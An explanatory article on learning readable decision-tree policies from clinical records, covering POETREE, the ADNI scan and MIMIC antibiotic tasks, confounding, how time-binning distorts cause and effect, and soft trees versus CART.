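# Decision-tree policies for repeated clinical decisions: readable rules for disease monitoring and intensive care

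## Repeated clinical decisions, policies and decision trees

A decision-tree policy is a rule for a medical decision that recurs for the same patient, such as whether to order another brain scan or start an antibiotic. It consists of a short series of tests on the patient's measurements, and each path through the tests ends in an action. Computers can learn such rules from the records of past patients. In *POETREE* (short for Policy Extraction through decision Trees), Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) describe a version in which the tests can change from one visit to the next as the patient's history grows.

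A patient with memory problems might return to a clinic about every six months. At each visit, a doctor rates the severity of the patient's impairment on the Clinical Dementia Rating scale and checks the last MRI scan for the size of the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory and shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The doctor then decides whether to order another scan.

| Visit | Dementia rating | Hippocampus on the last scan | New scan? |
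|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questionable | Below average | Yes |
| 2 | Questionable | Below average | Yes |
| 3 | Severe | Below average | No |

The case follows the last three visits of a typical patient described by Pace and colleagues. The doctor keeps ordering scans to track the disease while the diagnosis is uncertain, but another scan would add no useful information once the dementia is clear.

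Each visit is a *time step*, one decision point in the data. The *observation* is the set of measurements available at that time step. Here, it consists of the current rating (normal, questionable or severe) and the previous visit's scan result (no scan, below-average volume, average volume or above-average volume). The *action* is the doctor's choice at that time step. The *history* is what the doctor observed and did before the current time step, or a model's summary of it.

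A *policy* is a rule that uses the observation and the history to give an action, or a probability for each action. Pace and colleagues write it as π(aₜ | zₜ, hₜ), the probability of action a at time step t given the observation z and the history h. For each patient at each time step, these probabilities add up to 1. If a policy learned from clinicians gives a patient a probability of 0.8 for a scan and 0.2 for no scan, this suggests that clinicians scanned about four in five similar patients.

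Statisticians also study policies, which they call dynamic treatment regimes. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, define a regime as a sequence of decision rules, one for each decision point. Each rule takes the patient's measurements and treatments so far and returns the next treatment.

### A tree with three leaves

A decision tree for the scan could have two gates (the tests at its inner nodes) and three leaves (its end points). The first gate tests whether the dementia rating is severe. If it is, the path ends at a "no scan" leaf. If not, the second gate tests whether the last scan showed below-average hippocampal volume. If it did, the path ends at a "scan" leaf, and otherwise at a second "no scan" leaf. At the first two visits, the rating of the patient in the table is not severe and the last scan showed below-average volume, so the path ends at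 "scan". At the third visit, the rating is severe, so the path ends at "no scan".

This small tree stays the same at every visit, whereas the tree in *POETREE* can differ by visit and by patient. For a patient with the history in the table, a change in the dementia rating can lead to another scan even if the latest hippocampal volume is acceptable. For a patient who already had severe dementia at the first visit, the later trees lead to "no scan" unless the patient unexpectedly recovers.

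Clinicians know decision trees from published guidelines. The National Academies' *Examples of Clinical Practice Guidelines and Related Materials* lists flowcharts and decision trees among the standard ways to present a guideline, along with free text and if-then statements. The scan decision has a direct precedent in *Cost-Effectiveness of Magnetic Resonance Imaging with a New Contrast Agent* (Biasutti, Dufour and colleagues, 2012), which contains a diagnostic flowchart for patients with mild cognitive impairment, the stage between normal ageing and dementia. With a physician's help, Pace and colleagues condensed that flowchart into a tree of the same kind as their learned ones.

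A decision tree that software extracted from records looks just like one that a guideline committee wrote, even though no committee has weighed the evidence behind its thresholds. But because the tree is readable, readers have a chance to spot a bad threshold. Wang and Tom limit their tutorial to simple, interpretable models because flexible machine-learning methods produce complicated rules that are hard to interpret and put into practice.

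### Risk scores and policies

Many clinical models give a prediction without recommending an action. For example, a risk score might give a 15% chance that a patient in intensive care has a bacterial infection. A policy gives the action to take, such as "start antibiotics" or "wait".

A threshold turns the score into a policy, such as "start antibiotics when the risk is above 10%". Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about harms and benefits that the score does not contain. Suppose treatment gives an infected patient a benefit B and does an uninfected patient harm H. At risk p, the expected gain from treating is pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive exactly when p is greater than H/(B + H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. If the two are equal, it is 50%, and the patient with the 15% risk goes untreated. Two hospitals can therefore use the same score, with the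 same accuracy, and have very different policies.

Some decisions need more than one threshold. At the third visit, the patient in the table has the highest probability of dementia but gets no scan, because a scan is most useful when the diagnosis is uncertain. A policy based on a dementia score would need a lower and an upper cut-off, with scans only for scores between them. A tree can express this with two gates.

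A risk score learned from hospital records predicts patients' outcomes under the care they usually get. Some patients have a low predicted risk of death because doctors treat people like them quickly. A rule that withheld treatment from everyone with a low score would take away the care that keeps these patients' risk low.

### The hidden disease state

A score or a tree can use only signs of the disease, such as the rating and the scan. The disease itself is a *hidden state*. According to ADNI's *Alzheimer’s Disease Neuroimaging Protocol* (2005), the founding plan of a large North American study of the disease, a clinical diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's is about 90% accurate, and far less accurate at early stages. Only an autopsy can confirm it with certainty. Researchers call this kind of decision problem *partially observable*, which means that the latest observation does not contain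 everything relevant to the choice.

Pace and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 1,000 simulated patients, each with or without a disease, over nine time steps. The simulated doctor treats anyone who tested positive at the current time step or either of the two before it. The doctor therefore treats a patient who tests negative now but tested positive two steps ago, and does not treat one who has never tested positive. A rule that uses only the current test cannot reproduce both decisions, however many gates it has.

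In the scan decision, too, three ratings and four scan results make twelve possible observations, and a rule that ignores history must give the same answer to every patient with the same observation. A patient whose rating has been questionable for two years can therefore get the same answer as one whose rating was normal until last month.

One standard solution is to combine the history and the observation into a *belief*, a probability for each possible disease state, and to choose the action from the belief. Pace and colleagues instead use a tree whose gates test measurements that clinicians recognise, such as a temperature or a dementia rating, and use the history to change the tree. A reader can understand the resulting rule, but the summary of the history that shaped it is a row of numbers with no obvious clinical meaning.

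### Copying clinicians or improving outcomes

A policy learned from records can have one of two aims, and much of the confusion about medical AI policies comes from mixing them up.

The first aim is to copy clinicians' decisions. *Behaviour cloning* trains a model to predict the recorded action from the patient's state, as in ordinary classification. Each past time step is an example, the clinician's action is the correct label, and training looks for the policy with the smallest average error. *POETREE* uses this approach to describe how clinicians decide, partly because practice varies between regions and institutions for no good medical reason, and an explicit description makes the variation visible. Behaviour cloning does not require judging whether the decisions were good. This is convenient, but it is also the main limitation, because an accurate copy includes the clinicians' habits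 and mistakes.

The second aim is to improve on the recorded decisions. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses only past records to look for the policy that maximises an outcome score, called the reward. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, reviewed 21 studies that applied reinforcement learning to intensive care, 16 of them on drug dosing. In one study of blood-glucose targets for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient died. The quality of the learned policy depends on the choice of reward, and Liu and colleagues point out that short-term changes in glucose or the development of complications might have been more relevant to a glucose policy than death within 90 days.

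Reinforcement learning had its best-known successes in games, where a program can play badly at first and improve by trial and error. A program that learned this way on patients would give some of them treatment that no doctor would choose, and Pace and colleagues call such experiments "both unethical and impractical". Medical policies therefore have to be learned from existing patient records. A randomised trial can then compare the finished policy with usual care, under supervision, once other tests have given some reason to expect benefit. Learning from records is attractive in intensive care because trials have left many treatment questions unsettled. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 9% for the share of treatment recommendations there that rest on randomised trials, and many patients are too ill to enter one.

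### Confounding

Records show what happened to patients whom doctors chose to treat, and doctors do not choose at random. *Confounding* occurs when something that affects both the treatment and the outcome makes the treatment look better or worse than it is.

Doctors in intensive care give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, mostly to the sickest patients. Suppose a unit has 100 patients in severe shock and 100 in mild shock, and vasopressors lower the death rate in both groups.

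| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe shock | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) |
| Mild shock | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 8 of 80 die (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 die (33%) | 18 of 100 die (18%) |

A program using only the bottom row would estimate that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death, and would learn to withhold it. Comparing patients within each level of severity removes the error, but only if the records include severity. A doctor may have started the drug because the patient's skin looked mottled, but not recorded that sign.

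Methods for learning better treatment from records usually assume that there are *no unmeasured confounders*. As Wang and Tom state it, this means that once the analysis accounts for the recorded measurements and earlier treatments, the treatment chosen at each decision point is unrelated to how the patient would have fared under each option. The data cannot confirm this assumption because the information that would refute it was not recorded.

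Behaviour cloning avoids the most serious errors caused by unrecorded clinical findings, because it does not estimate treatment effects. These findings can still make clinicians' decisions appear random in the data. For example, two patients with identical records may get different treatment because one had mottled skin that nobody recorded.

### Two sources of records: ADNI and MIMIC

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) began in 2004 and follows healthy older people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease over repeated visits at more than 60 sites in the United States and Canada. Its 2005 protocol set the MRI schedule in advance. All three groups were to have scans at 0, 6, 12 and 24 months, with further scans at 36 months for healthy participants and at 18 and 36 months for those with mild impairment.

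Because of that timetable, a policy cloned from ADNI data partly describes a research protocol. Most scans in ADNI were done because they were due, rather than because a doctor had weighed up the case, as in the opening example. Even a fall in scanning after diagnosis can come from the study's design. Under later amendments to the protocol of the second phase (ADNI, 2010), people who had enrolled with Alzheimer's disease no longer came to the clinic, while people who developed it during the study were still scheduled for a scan every two years.

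MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a public database of deidentified patient records from one Boston hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. It has several versions. The current one, described in *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022.

Pace and colleagues used the previous version, MIMIC-III, for their antibiotic task. Staff recorded these data during routine care, so a prescription in MIMIC reflects a clinician's decision, and predicting it is a better test of how well a policy copies clinicians than predicting a scheduled scan. But the data come from a single hospital. Liu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, 15 of which used MIMIC-III or its predecessor, and warn that local protocols, equipment and patient preferences may keep a policy learned there from working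 elsewhere.

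## Dividing a patient's record into time steps

A per-timestep rule is the small tree of thresholds that a reader sees for one patient at one time step. In a memory clinic, a time step roughly matches a moment of decision, because the doctor sees the patient, reads the results and decides about the scan at one visit. Intensive care has no such natural unit. Monitors track the heart rate continuously, blood results arrive every few hours, and a nurse may change an infusion twice in ten minutes and then leave it alone all night. Researchers create the time steps afterwards by cutting the record into windows of equal length, which they call *binning* or temporal resampling.

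### From a continuous record to equal windows

The researcher picks a starting time t₀ and a window width Δt. Window k runs from t₀ + kΔt up to the start of the next window. The measurements in each window become one row of numbers, usually averages, and the treatments become one action.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, divided patient records from MIMIC-III into time steps. They used data from up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to up to 52 hours after it, which gives each patient at most 80 one-hour steps or 20 four-hour steps. Each step has 33 measurements that change over time and five background facts, such as age. The action combines the total volume of intravenous fluid given during the step with the highest dose of vasopressor. Each has five levels, so there are 25 possible actions.

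The cutoffs for the fluid levels scale with the window, so its width also affects which action a treatment is recorded as. Suppose a patient receives 400 mL of fluid in one hour and none in the next three. With one-hour windows, this is level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by three windows at level 0. With a four-hour window, it is level 1. A tree trained on the one-hour data could have a leaf for rapid infusion, but one trained on the four-hour data could not distinguish this infusion from a slow drip of the same volume.

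### How binning can reverse cause and effect

The researcher also has to match actions with measurements. Matching an action with measurements from the same window is risky, because some of them came after the action and already reflect its effect. Sun and Tang avoid this by matching each action with the measurements up to the end of the previous window. But that can hide the measurement that prompted the action, as in this invented record of a patient on an insulin infusion:

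| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:30 | Glucose 7.0 mmol/L, insulin running at 2 units an hour |
| 09:30 | Glucose 7.4 |
| 10:15 | Glucose 14.0 |
| 10:30 | Nurse raises insulin to 6 units an hour |
| 11:45 | Glucose 10.0 |
| 12:45 | Glucose 8.0 |
| 13:00 | Nurse lowers insulin to 3 units an hour |

The nurse raises the insulin after a spike and lowers it once the glucose has come down. Two-hour windows starting at 08:00 turn the record into this:

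| Window | Mean glucose in the previous window | Mean insulin rate in this window |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00–12:00 | 7.2 | 5.0 (up from 2.0) |
| 12:00–14:00 | 12.0 | 4.5 (down from 5.0) |

Now the nurse seems to raise insulin when glucose is normal and lower it when glucose is high. The glucose spike appears to come after the insulin increase it prompted. A tree cloned from many records like this one could learn to reduce insulin when glucose is above 10.

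Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often binning reverses the order of a glucose reading and the response to it. Among 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin in MIMIC-IV, they found 41,391 cases in which staff raised the insulin after a reading above 10.0 mmol/L, or reduced or stopped it after one below 3.9. In over 70% of these cases, the reading and the response fell in the same window, so binning reversed them. The share grew as the windows widened from one hour to four.

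Simple arithmetic gives similar figures. If readings are spread evenly over time, a response that comes d minutes after a reading falls in the same window with probability 1 − d/Δt, as long as d is shorter than the window length Δt. The median delay after a high reading was 14 minutes, which gives 77% for one-hour windows and 94% for four-hour windows. The problem affects slower decisions less. If a doctor waits three hours for a blood result before starting an antibiotic, the test and the antibiotic fall in the same four-hour window only 25% of the time. The ADNI scan task largely avoids the problem because its time steps are real visits and its scan measurement comes from the previous visit.

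Averaging the readings within a time step can also hide dangerous values. A dangerously low glucose of 3.0 and a high one of 11.0 average to 7.0, which is normal. Frost and colleagues found that binning hid many low and high readings this way and often merged several insulin adjustments into one.

### Choosing the width of a window

Most sepsis researchers use four-hour windows. Sun and Tang trace the practice to the "AI Clinician", a sepsis treatment policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Ten of the 13 sepsis studies they list used only four-hour windows.

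Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* that shorter windows would be better with unlimited data. The measurements would be closer to what the clinician knew when choosing the treatment, which helps to control confounding, and the policy could respond faster to changes. With limited data, however, the extra flexibility can make the learned policy unstable. They chose one-hour windows for their main model because clinicians treating sepsis make decisions more often than every four hours, but they considered four-hour windows defensible too.

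The confounding can be severe enough to reverse the estimated effect of a treatment. Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, simulated a system in which low recent measurements made an action more likely. They gave the learning program every fact about the system except the effect of the action. When the actions did not depend on the measurements, the program estimated the effect accurately at every window width. When the dependence was strong, windows spanning 20 or 25 of the original steps produced an estimate with the wrong sign, because averaging had removed the measurements that drove both the action and the later outcome. A model that kept the exact times estimated the effect correctly. The simulated system was a spring with random noise, so the result shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often it happens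 in hospitals.

Sun and Tang compared four time-step widths on the sepsis data. The last column in the table below shows the AUROC of a model that copies clinicians' actions. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, averaged here over the possible actions. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Window | Maximum time steps | Intensive-care stays available | AUROC for copying clinicians |
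|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 18,995 | 0.77 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 18,987 | 0.80 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 18,906 | 0.81 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 18,783 | 0.78 |

Four-hour windows have the highest score, but this only weakly supports the custom of using them, because each window width defines a different set of actions to predict. Sun and Tang favour one- and two-hour windows for policies meant to improve treatment, but the margins were small. On test data in four-hour windows, the main set of policies had estimated scores of 94.4 to 94.9, compared with 94.1 for clinicians, on a scale where 100 means that every patient survives.

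### Patients who disappear from the data

Dividing records into time steps also removes some patients, and the resulting rules are supported only for people like those who remain. In the sepsis data, stays shorter than one window are excluded, so widening the windows from one hour to eight removes 212 stays, or about 1%. To compare the widths fairly, Sun and Tang kept only the 18,377 stays that appeared in all four datasets, and they warn that this may introduce selection bias. Every remaining record spans at least eight hours, so the results don't cover patients who died or left intensive care sooner.

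The exclusions in ADNI probably matter more. Pace and colleagues dropped visits without a dementia rating and visits more than six months after the previous one. This left 1,626 patients with at least two visits each and a median of three. If clinic visits followed the 2005 scan schedule, healthy participants and people with Alzheimer's disease had a one-year gap after their third visit, at 12 months, so the six-month limit ends their records there. People with mild impairment had more frequent scans, so their records could continue to 24 months.

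A tree learned from these data therefore probably describes the first year or two of a closely scheduled study. It offers little basis for a decision about someone who returns after 14 months, perhaps because illness kept them away. Even for the visits that remain, the tree uses the dementia rating and the last scan but not the time since the previous visit, so it treats a rating that worsened in three months the same as one that worsened in six.

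For the antibiotic task, Pace and colleagues excluded MIMIC-III patients who had a missing value for any of the eight measurements or whose measurements were not consecutive, leaving 4,222 patients with up to six time steps each. Five of the eight measurements come from blood tests: white blood cell count, hematocrit, hemoglobin, creatinine and potassium. Hospital staff tend to test more often when they are worried about a patient, so the exclusions probably removed many of the more stable patients. The resulting rule covers people with a full set of results at every step. On a real ward, creatinine may be missing in a given window, and someone would have to decide what value to enter before the model could run.

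### A simulated trial of binned data

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026 and found that 43 had resampled their data into time windows. In their list, 16 of the 43 used only four-hour windows, and the widths ranged from ten minutes to six months. Of the other seven, three had data already at regular intervals, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and one modelled the irregular timing. Only three of the 50 studies included a prospective trial in people, so the literature offers little direct evidence of how this binning affects patients.

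To test its effects safely, Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator, a model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. They simulated ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children, using 18 of these virtual patients for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. They changed the simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. A reinforcement-learning program acted as the clinician, and the team chose a version that reached 70–80% of the program's best performance, which left room for improvement.

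The program's decisions supplied the training data, in four versions:

- the original record, with the natural gaps between decisions
- an interpolated record that treated every ten-minute step as a new decision
- a record in two-hour windows
- a record in four-hour windows

The team trained neural networks on each version by behaviour cloning and by two offline reinforcement learning methods, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, which keep the policy close to the recorded actions. They then ran the trained policies on the six test patients in the simulator.

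When trained on the original record, both reinforcement-learning methods outperformed the simulated clinician. Performance fell with interpolation, further with two-hour windows and furthest with four-hour windows. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original record. Behaviour cloning, the approach behind *POETREE*, did very badly on binned data. Nearly all of its simulated episodes ended early because glucose went below 0.6 or above 33.3 mmol/L.

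Frost and colleagues also estimated each policy's performance from the data, a step known as off-policy evaluation. For the reinforcement-learning policies trained on binned data, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the results in the simulator, so a researcher with only the binned records would have missed the problem. With the original and interpolated records, the estimates were fairly accurate. Sun and Tang also had to judge their policies from binned records, which is a reason for caution about the small differences they found between window widths.

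The 60% figure comes from a harsh test. Decisions were 65 minutes apart on average, so a four-hour window typically merged three or four of them. The gaps were also random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. The simulated policies had only four kinds of input (glucose, insulin rate, time of day and carbohydrate intake), and a fuller hospital record might make up for some of the lost detail. Frost and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that they varied the timing of decisions but not of measurements, and did not test methods that first learn a model of how patients respond.

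Policies trained on the original record also did best when the simulator allowed a decision every ten minutes. This suggests that the original record didn't win only because its irregular gaps matched those in the test.

### Which effects carry over to trees

Frost and colleagues did not test trees, but the reversal of cause and effect happens before training starts, so it affects a tree as much as a neural network. A recurrent tree, which carries forward a summary of the patient's history, cannot correct it. In the invented record, the inputs for the nurse's decision omit the glucose of 14.0 that prompted it, and no summary of earlier windows contains that value.

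Because a tree's rules are readable, a clinician would probably notice one that lowers insulin when glucose is high. A subtler error, such as a temperature threshold that averaging has shifted by half a degree, would be much harder to spot. The clinician also needs to know that such a threshold applies to a four-hour average rather than to the number on the monitor.

The loss may differ in size for an antibiotic tree, which makes a yes-or-no choice that a doctor can overrule. The simulated policies set a continuous insulin dose and acted without supervision for up to 48 hours, so their errors could build up. Frost and colleagues say that results may differ for discrete choices, although they saw a similar decline in a simple maze game with discrete moves.

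The inflated estimates are probably a greater danger for trees that recommend treatment than for trees that copy clinicians. Frost and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement-learning methods found actions that scored well only because of distortions in the binned data. A tree that copies clinicians doesn't search for high-scoring actions, so it is less likely to choose an action because of those distortions.

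### Keeping the natural intervals

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual decision times and using a *semi-Markov decision process*, a model in which decisions can last for different lengths of time. In the usual fixed-step model, every decision lasts one step. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedGym* that such a model cannot distinguish the effects of the same treatment given for different durations.

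In the semi-Markov version, decision k happens at time tₖ and lasts until the next decision, a duration of Δtₖ = tₖ₊₁ − tₖ. The model describes the probability of the next state and the duration together, given the current state and action. During training, the value of a decision is compared with

r + γ^Δt V(s′)

where r is the reward collected during the interval, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Frost and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for each ten-minute step. The value of the next state therefore has a weight of 0.99 after a ten-minute decision, and 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89 after a two-hour one. Binned data would count either as a single step.

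For a cloned tree, which uses no rewards, the remedy would be simpler. Each real decision would become one training example, with the latest measurements available at that moment. But decisions are hard to find in a hospital record, which does not list them as the simulator did. If a nurse checks the glucose and decides to leave the insulin alone, the record may show only the glucose reading. Even without fixed windows, the researcher still has to choose which moments count as decisions.

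A tree could also use time directly. A gate could test whether more than six months have passed since the last visit, and a leaf could give both an action and its duration, such as "no scan, return in six months". *MedGym* includes a reinforcement-learning method that chooses both, but published tree policies that do so are hard to find. Elapsed time would need careful interpretation, because a short gap between visits may mean the doctor was already worried about the patient.

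## Learning a tree from the actions clinicians took

*POETREE* uses behaviour cloning to fit a *soft decision tree* to the recorded time steps. An ordinary decision tree sends a patient either left or right at each gate, but a soft tree gives each direction a probability, so every patient reaches every leaf with some probability. This makes it possible to train the whole tree at once by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Pace and colleagues took much of the design from *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017).

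### Gates, paths and leaves

The probability that a patient goes right at a gate is

g(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here x is the list of inputs, w holds one weight for each input, and b is a constant called the bias. The sigmoid function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive sum gives almost 1 and a large negative sum gives almost 0. In *POETREE*, the inputs are the current measurements and a summary of the patient's history.

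The invented tree below has two levels of gates and is for a decision about antibiotics. It uses only the patient's current temperature and white blood cell count, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The patient's temperature is 1.5 above average and the white cell count is 1.0 above.

| Gate | Temperature weight | White cell weight | Bias | Weighted sum | Probability of going right |
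|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Second, on the left | 0.1 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Second, on the right | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The *path probability* of a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it. The patient goes right twice with probability 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, and left twice with probability 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14.

Each leaf stores one score per action. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 2.2 for antibiotics and 0 for no antibiotics become 0.90 and 0.10. Each leaf's action probabilities are the same for every patient, and only the path probabilities differ.

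| Leaf | Path probability | Probability of antibiotics | Loss if the clinician gave antibiotics | Loss × path probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.14 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.322 |
| Left, right | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.055 |
| Right, left | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.222 |
| Right, right | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.051 |

The tree's answer can come from the most likely leaf or from the average over all four leaves, weighted by path probability. For the patient in the example, the most likely leaf gives a 90% probability of antibiotics and the average gives 63%. Frosst and Hinton found the average slightly more accurate, but explaining it requires every gate in the tree rather than only those on one path. Pace and colleagues therefore predict actions from the most likely leaf and use the average to express how confident the policy is.

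### The loss and one step of training

The loss measures how badly the tree predicts the recorded action. For one time step it is

L = −Σₗ Pₗ Σₖ aₖ log âₗₖ

where Pₗ is the path probability of leaf l, âₗₖ is the probability that the leaf gives to action k, and aₖ is 1 for the action the clinician took and 0 for the others. The inner sum is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the probability of the correct answer falls. If the clinician gave the example patient antibiotics, the last column of the table adds up to a loss of 0.65. If the clinician gave none, the loss would be 1.37.

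Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. In the example, the average loss is 0.34 on the right side of the first gate and 1.89 on the left, so training makes this patient more likely to go right. A plain gradient step of size 0.1 would raise the temperature weight from 1.20 to about 1.24. Together with the changes to the other weight and the bias, this would raise the probability of going right from 0.80 to 0.82. Pace and colleagues take much smaller steps, each based on 32 examples.

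The same step changes all four leaves in proportion to their path probabilities. With the gates held fixed, this loss is lowest when each leaf's probability of antibiotics equals the share of training time steps at which clinicians gave them, weighted by the path probability for that leaf. That probability is therefore roughly the clinicians' prescribing rate in the situations that tend to reach the leaf.

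Pace and colleagues also tried calculating the loss from the average of the leaves or from the most likely leaf alone. On the ADNI scan task, the three versions matched 76% to 78% of clinicians' decisions, each with a standard error of one percentage point, so the choice seems to matter little.

Gates can get stuck during training. The gradient for a gate is proportional to g(1 − g), where g is the probability that it sends a patient to the right branch. This product is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when g is 0.99. Frosst and Hinton found that some gates sent almost all inputs one way and then stopped learning. They added a penalty for uneven splits and halved its strength at each level down the tree, because uneven splits are more reasonable lower down. Pace and colleagues kept the penalty, which made their runs more consistent but hardly changed performance.

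A gate that mixes many measurements is also hard to read. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) adds a penalty that pushes each gate to rely on a few inputs. On a wine-classification dataset with 13 measurements, the penalty cut the effective number of inputs per gate from 8.9 to 1.5, but accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9%. On images of handwritten digits, accuracy rose slightly. To make its gates readable, *POETREE* mainly relies on converting them to single-variable thresholds after training.

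### How CART builds a tree

The classic algorithm for ordinary decision trees is CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It chooses one test at a time. Suppose clinicians gave antibiotics at 50 of 100 time steps. CART measures how mixed this group is by its Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p) for two actions, where p is the share with antibiotics. Here it is 0.50. A temperature test might send 40 time steps to the right branch, 32 of them with antibiotics, and 60 to the left, 18 of them with antibiotics. The two groups have impurities of 0.32 and 0.42, which average 0.38 when weighted by group size. CART tries every measurement and threshold, keeps the test with the lowest weighted average, and repeats the search within each group.

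This search is *greedy*, meaning it takes the best immediate step and never revisits an earlier test. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023) point out in *GradTree* that this can produce inaccurate trees. Suppose two unrelated signs are each present in half of patients, and doctors treat only the patients who have exactly one of them. A test for either sign alone leaves two groups in which doctors treated half the patients. Neither test lowers the impurity, so CART has no basis for choosing either as the first test, even though two levels of tests would reproduce the rule perfectly.

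Gradient descent can adjust the first and later gates together, but it does not work directly on hard splits. If a threshold moves from 38.0 °C to 38.1 °C, a patient at 38.6 °C still goes right and the loss stays the same. The loss jumps only when the threshold passes 38.6 °C and the patient switches sides. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and cannot be used to decide which way to move the threshold. Choosing which measurement to test poses a similar problem, because that choice is also discrete.

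A soft gate replaces the jump with a slope. Dividing the weighted sum by a small number, called the temperature, makes the slope steeper. A sum of 0.4 gives 0.60 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.1 and practically 1 at 0.01. At 0.01 the gate is nearly a hard split, and the difficulty returns. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) warns of numerical problems in training at such low temperatures.

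Marton and colleagues train trees with hard, single-variable splits by gradient descent, using a *straight-through operator*. The program uses the hard split to make its prediction but ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient. Their trees outperformed existing methods on benchmarks with two classes and were competitive on those with more. Soft gates are therefore optional when training a clinical tree by gradient descent.

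### Do soft trees copy clinicians better?

Pace and colleagues compared soft trees with CART on the ADNI scan task, using models that had no access to patient history. CART matched 69% of decisions and had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The soft tree matched 75%, with an AUROC of 0.53.

They suggest that soft gates may help with datasets of a few thousand patients because every patient contributes to every node. In CART, the patient in the worked example would affect only one leaf. Frosst and Hinton explain that the lower nodes of a tree are trained on only a small fraction of the data, so they tend to overfit. Sharing patients across nodes reduces overfitting but does not eliminate it, since a patient who reaches a leaf with probability 0.01 counts there as only a hundredth of an example.

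Sharing probably doesn't explain the ADNI result. Without history, a tree can separate patients into at most twelve groups, one for each possible observation, with an average of roughly 400 visits per group. The different training criteria, which Pace and colleagues also mention, may matter more.

An independent comparison did not find an advantage for soft trees. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) compared recurrent soft trees of the *POETREE* type with ordinary trees from a standard software library on four tasks. The ordinary trees used the current measurements, the previous action and simple totals from the patient's history.

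| Decision | Possible actions | AUROC, ordinary tree | AUROC, recurrent soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scan in ADNI | 2 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Drug class for rheumatoid arthritis | 8 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Fluids and vasopressors for sepsis | 25 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Fluids and sedatives for chronic lung disease | 25 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The gap is small on the scan task and large on the other three, where part of it probably comes from the inputs rather than the training method. Clinicians often repeat the last treatment, and an ordinary tree that used only the previous action scored 0.91 to 0.95 on those three tasks. Matsson and colleagues also tried only five random combinations of settings for each model and data split, which may have hurt a method that is hard to train. Still, before using a soft tree, it makes sense to check whether it beats an ordinary tree with a sensible summary of the history.

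Knowledge of how clinicians decide can help more than a new training method. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) splits the arthritis treatment decision among three ordinary trees. One predicts whether the patient will change treatment, another predicts the new treatment after a change, and the third predicts the first prescription. Together they reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for both a single tree and a recurrent neural network that used the full history. The same split did not improve results in sepsis, where staff adjust treatment continuously.

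### Growing and pruning the tree

Gradient descent can adjust the weights of a tree but not its shape. *POETREE* finds the shape by growing the tree during training:

1. Train a shallow tree.
2. Replace one leaf with a gate and two new leaves, and train the new parameters.
3. Keep the split if the tree predicts better on validation data, which are examples set aside from training. Otherwise, restore the leaf and leave it alone.
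4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no more leaves to try.
5. Train all the parameters together, then prune branches that validation patients are unlikely to reach.

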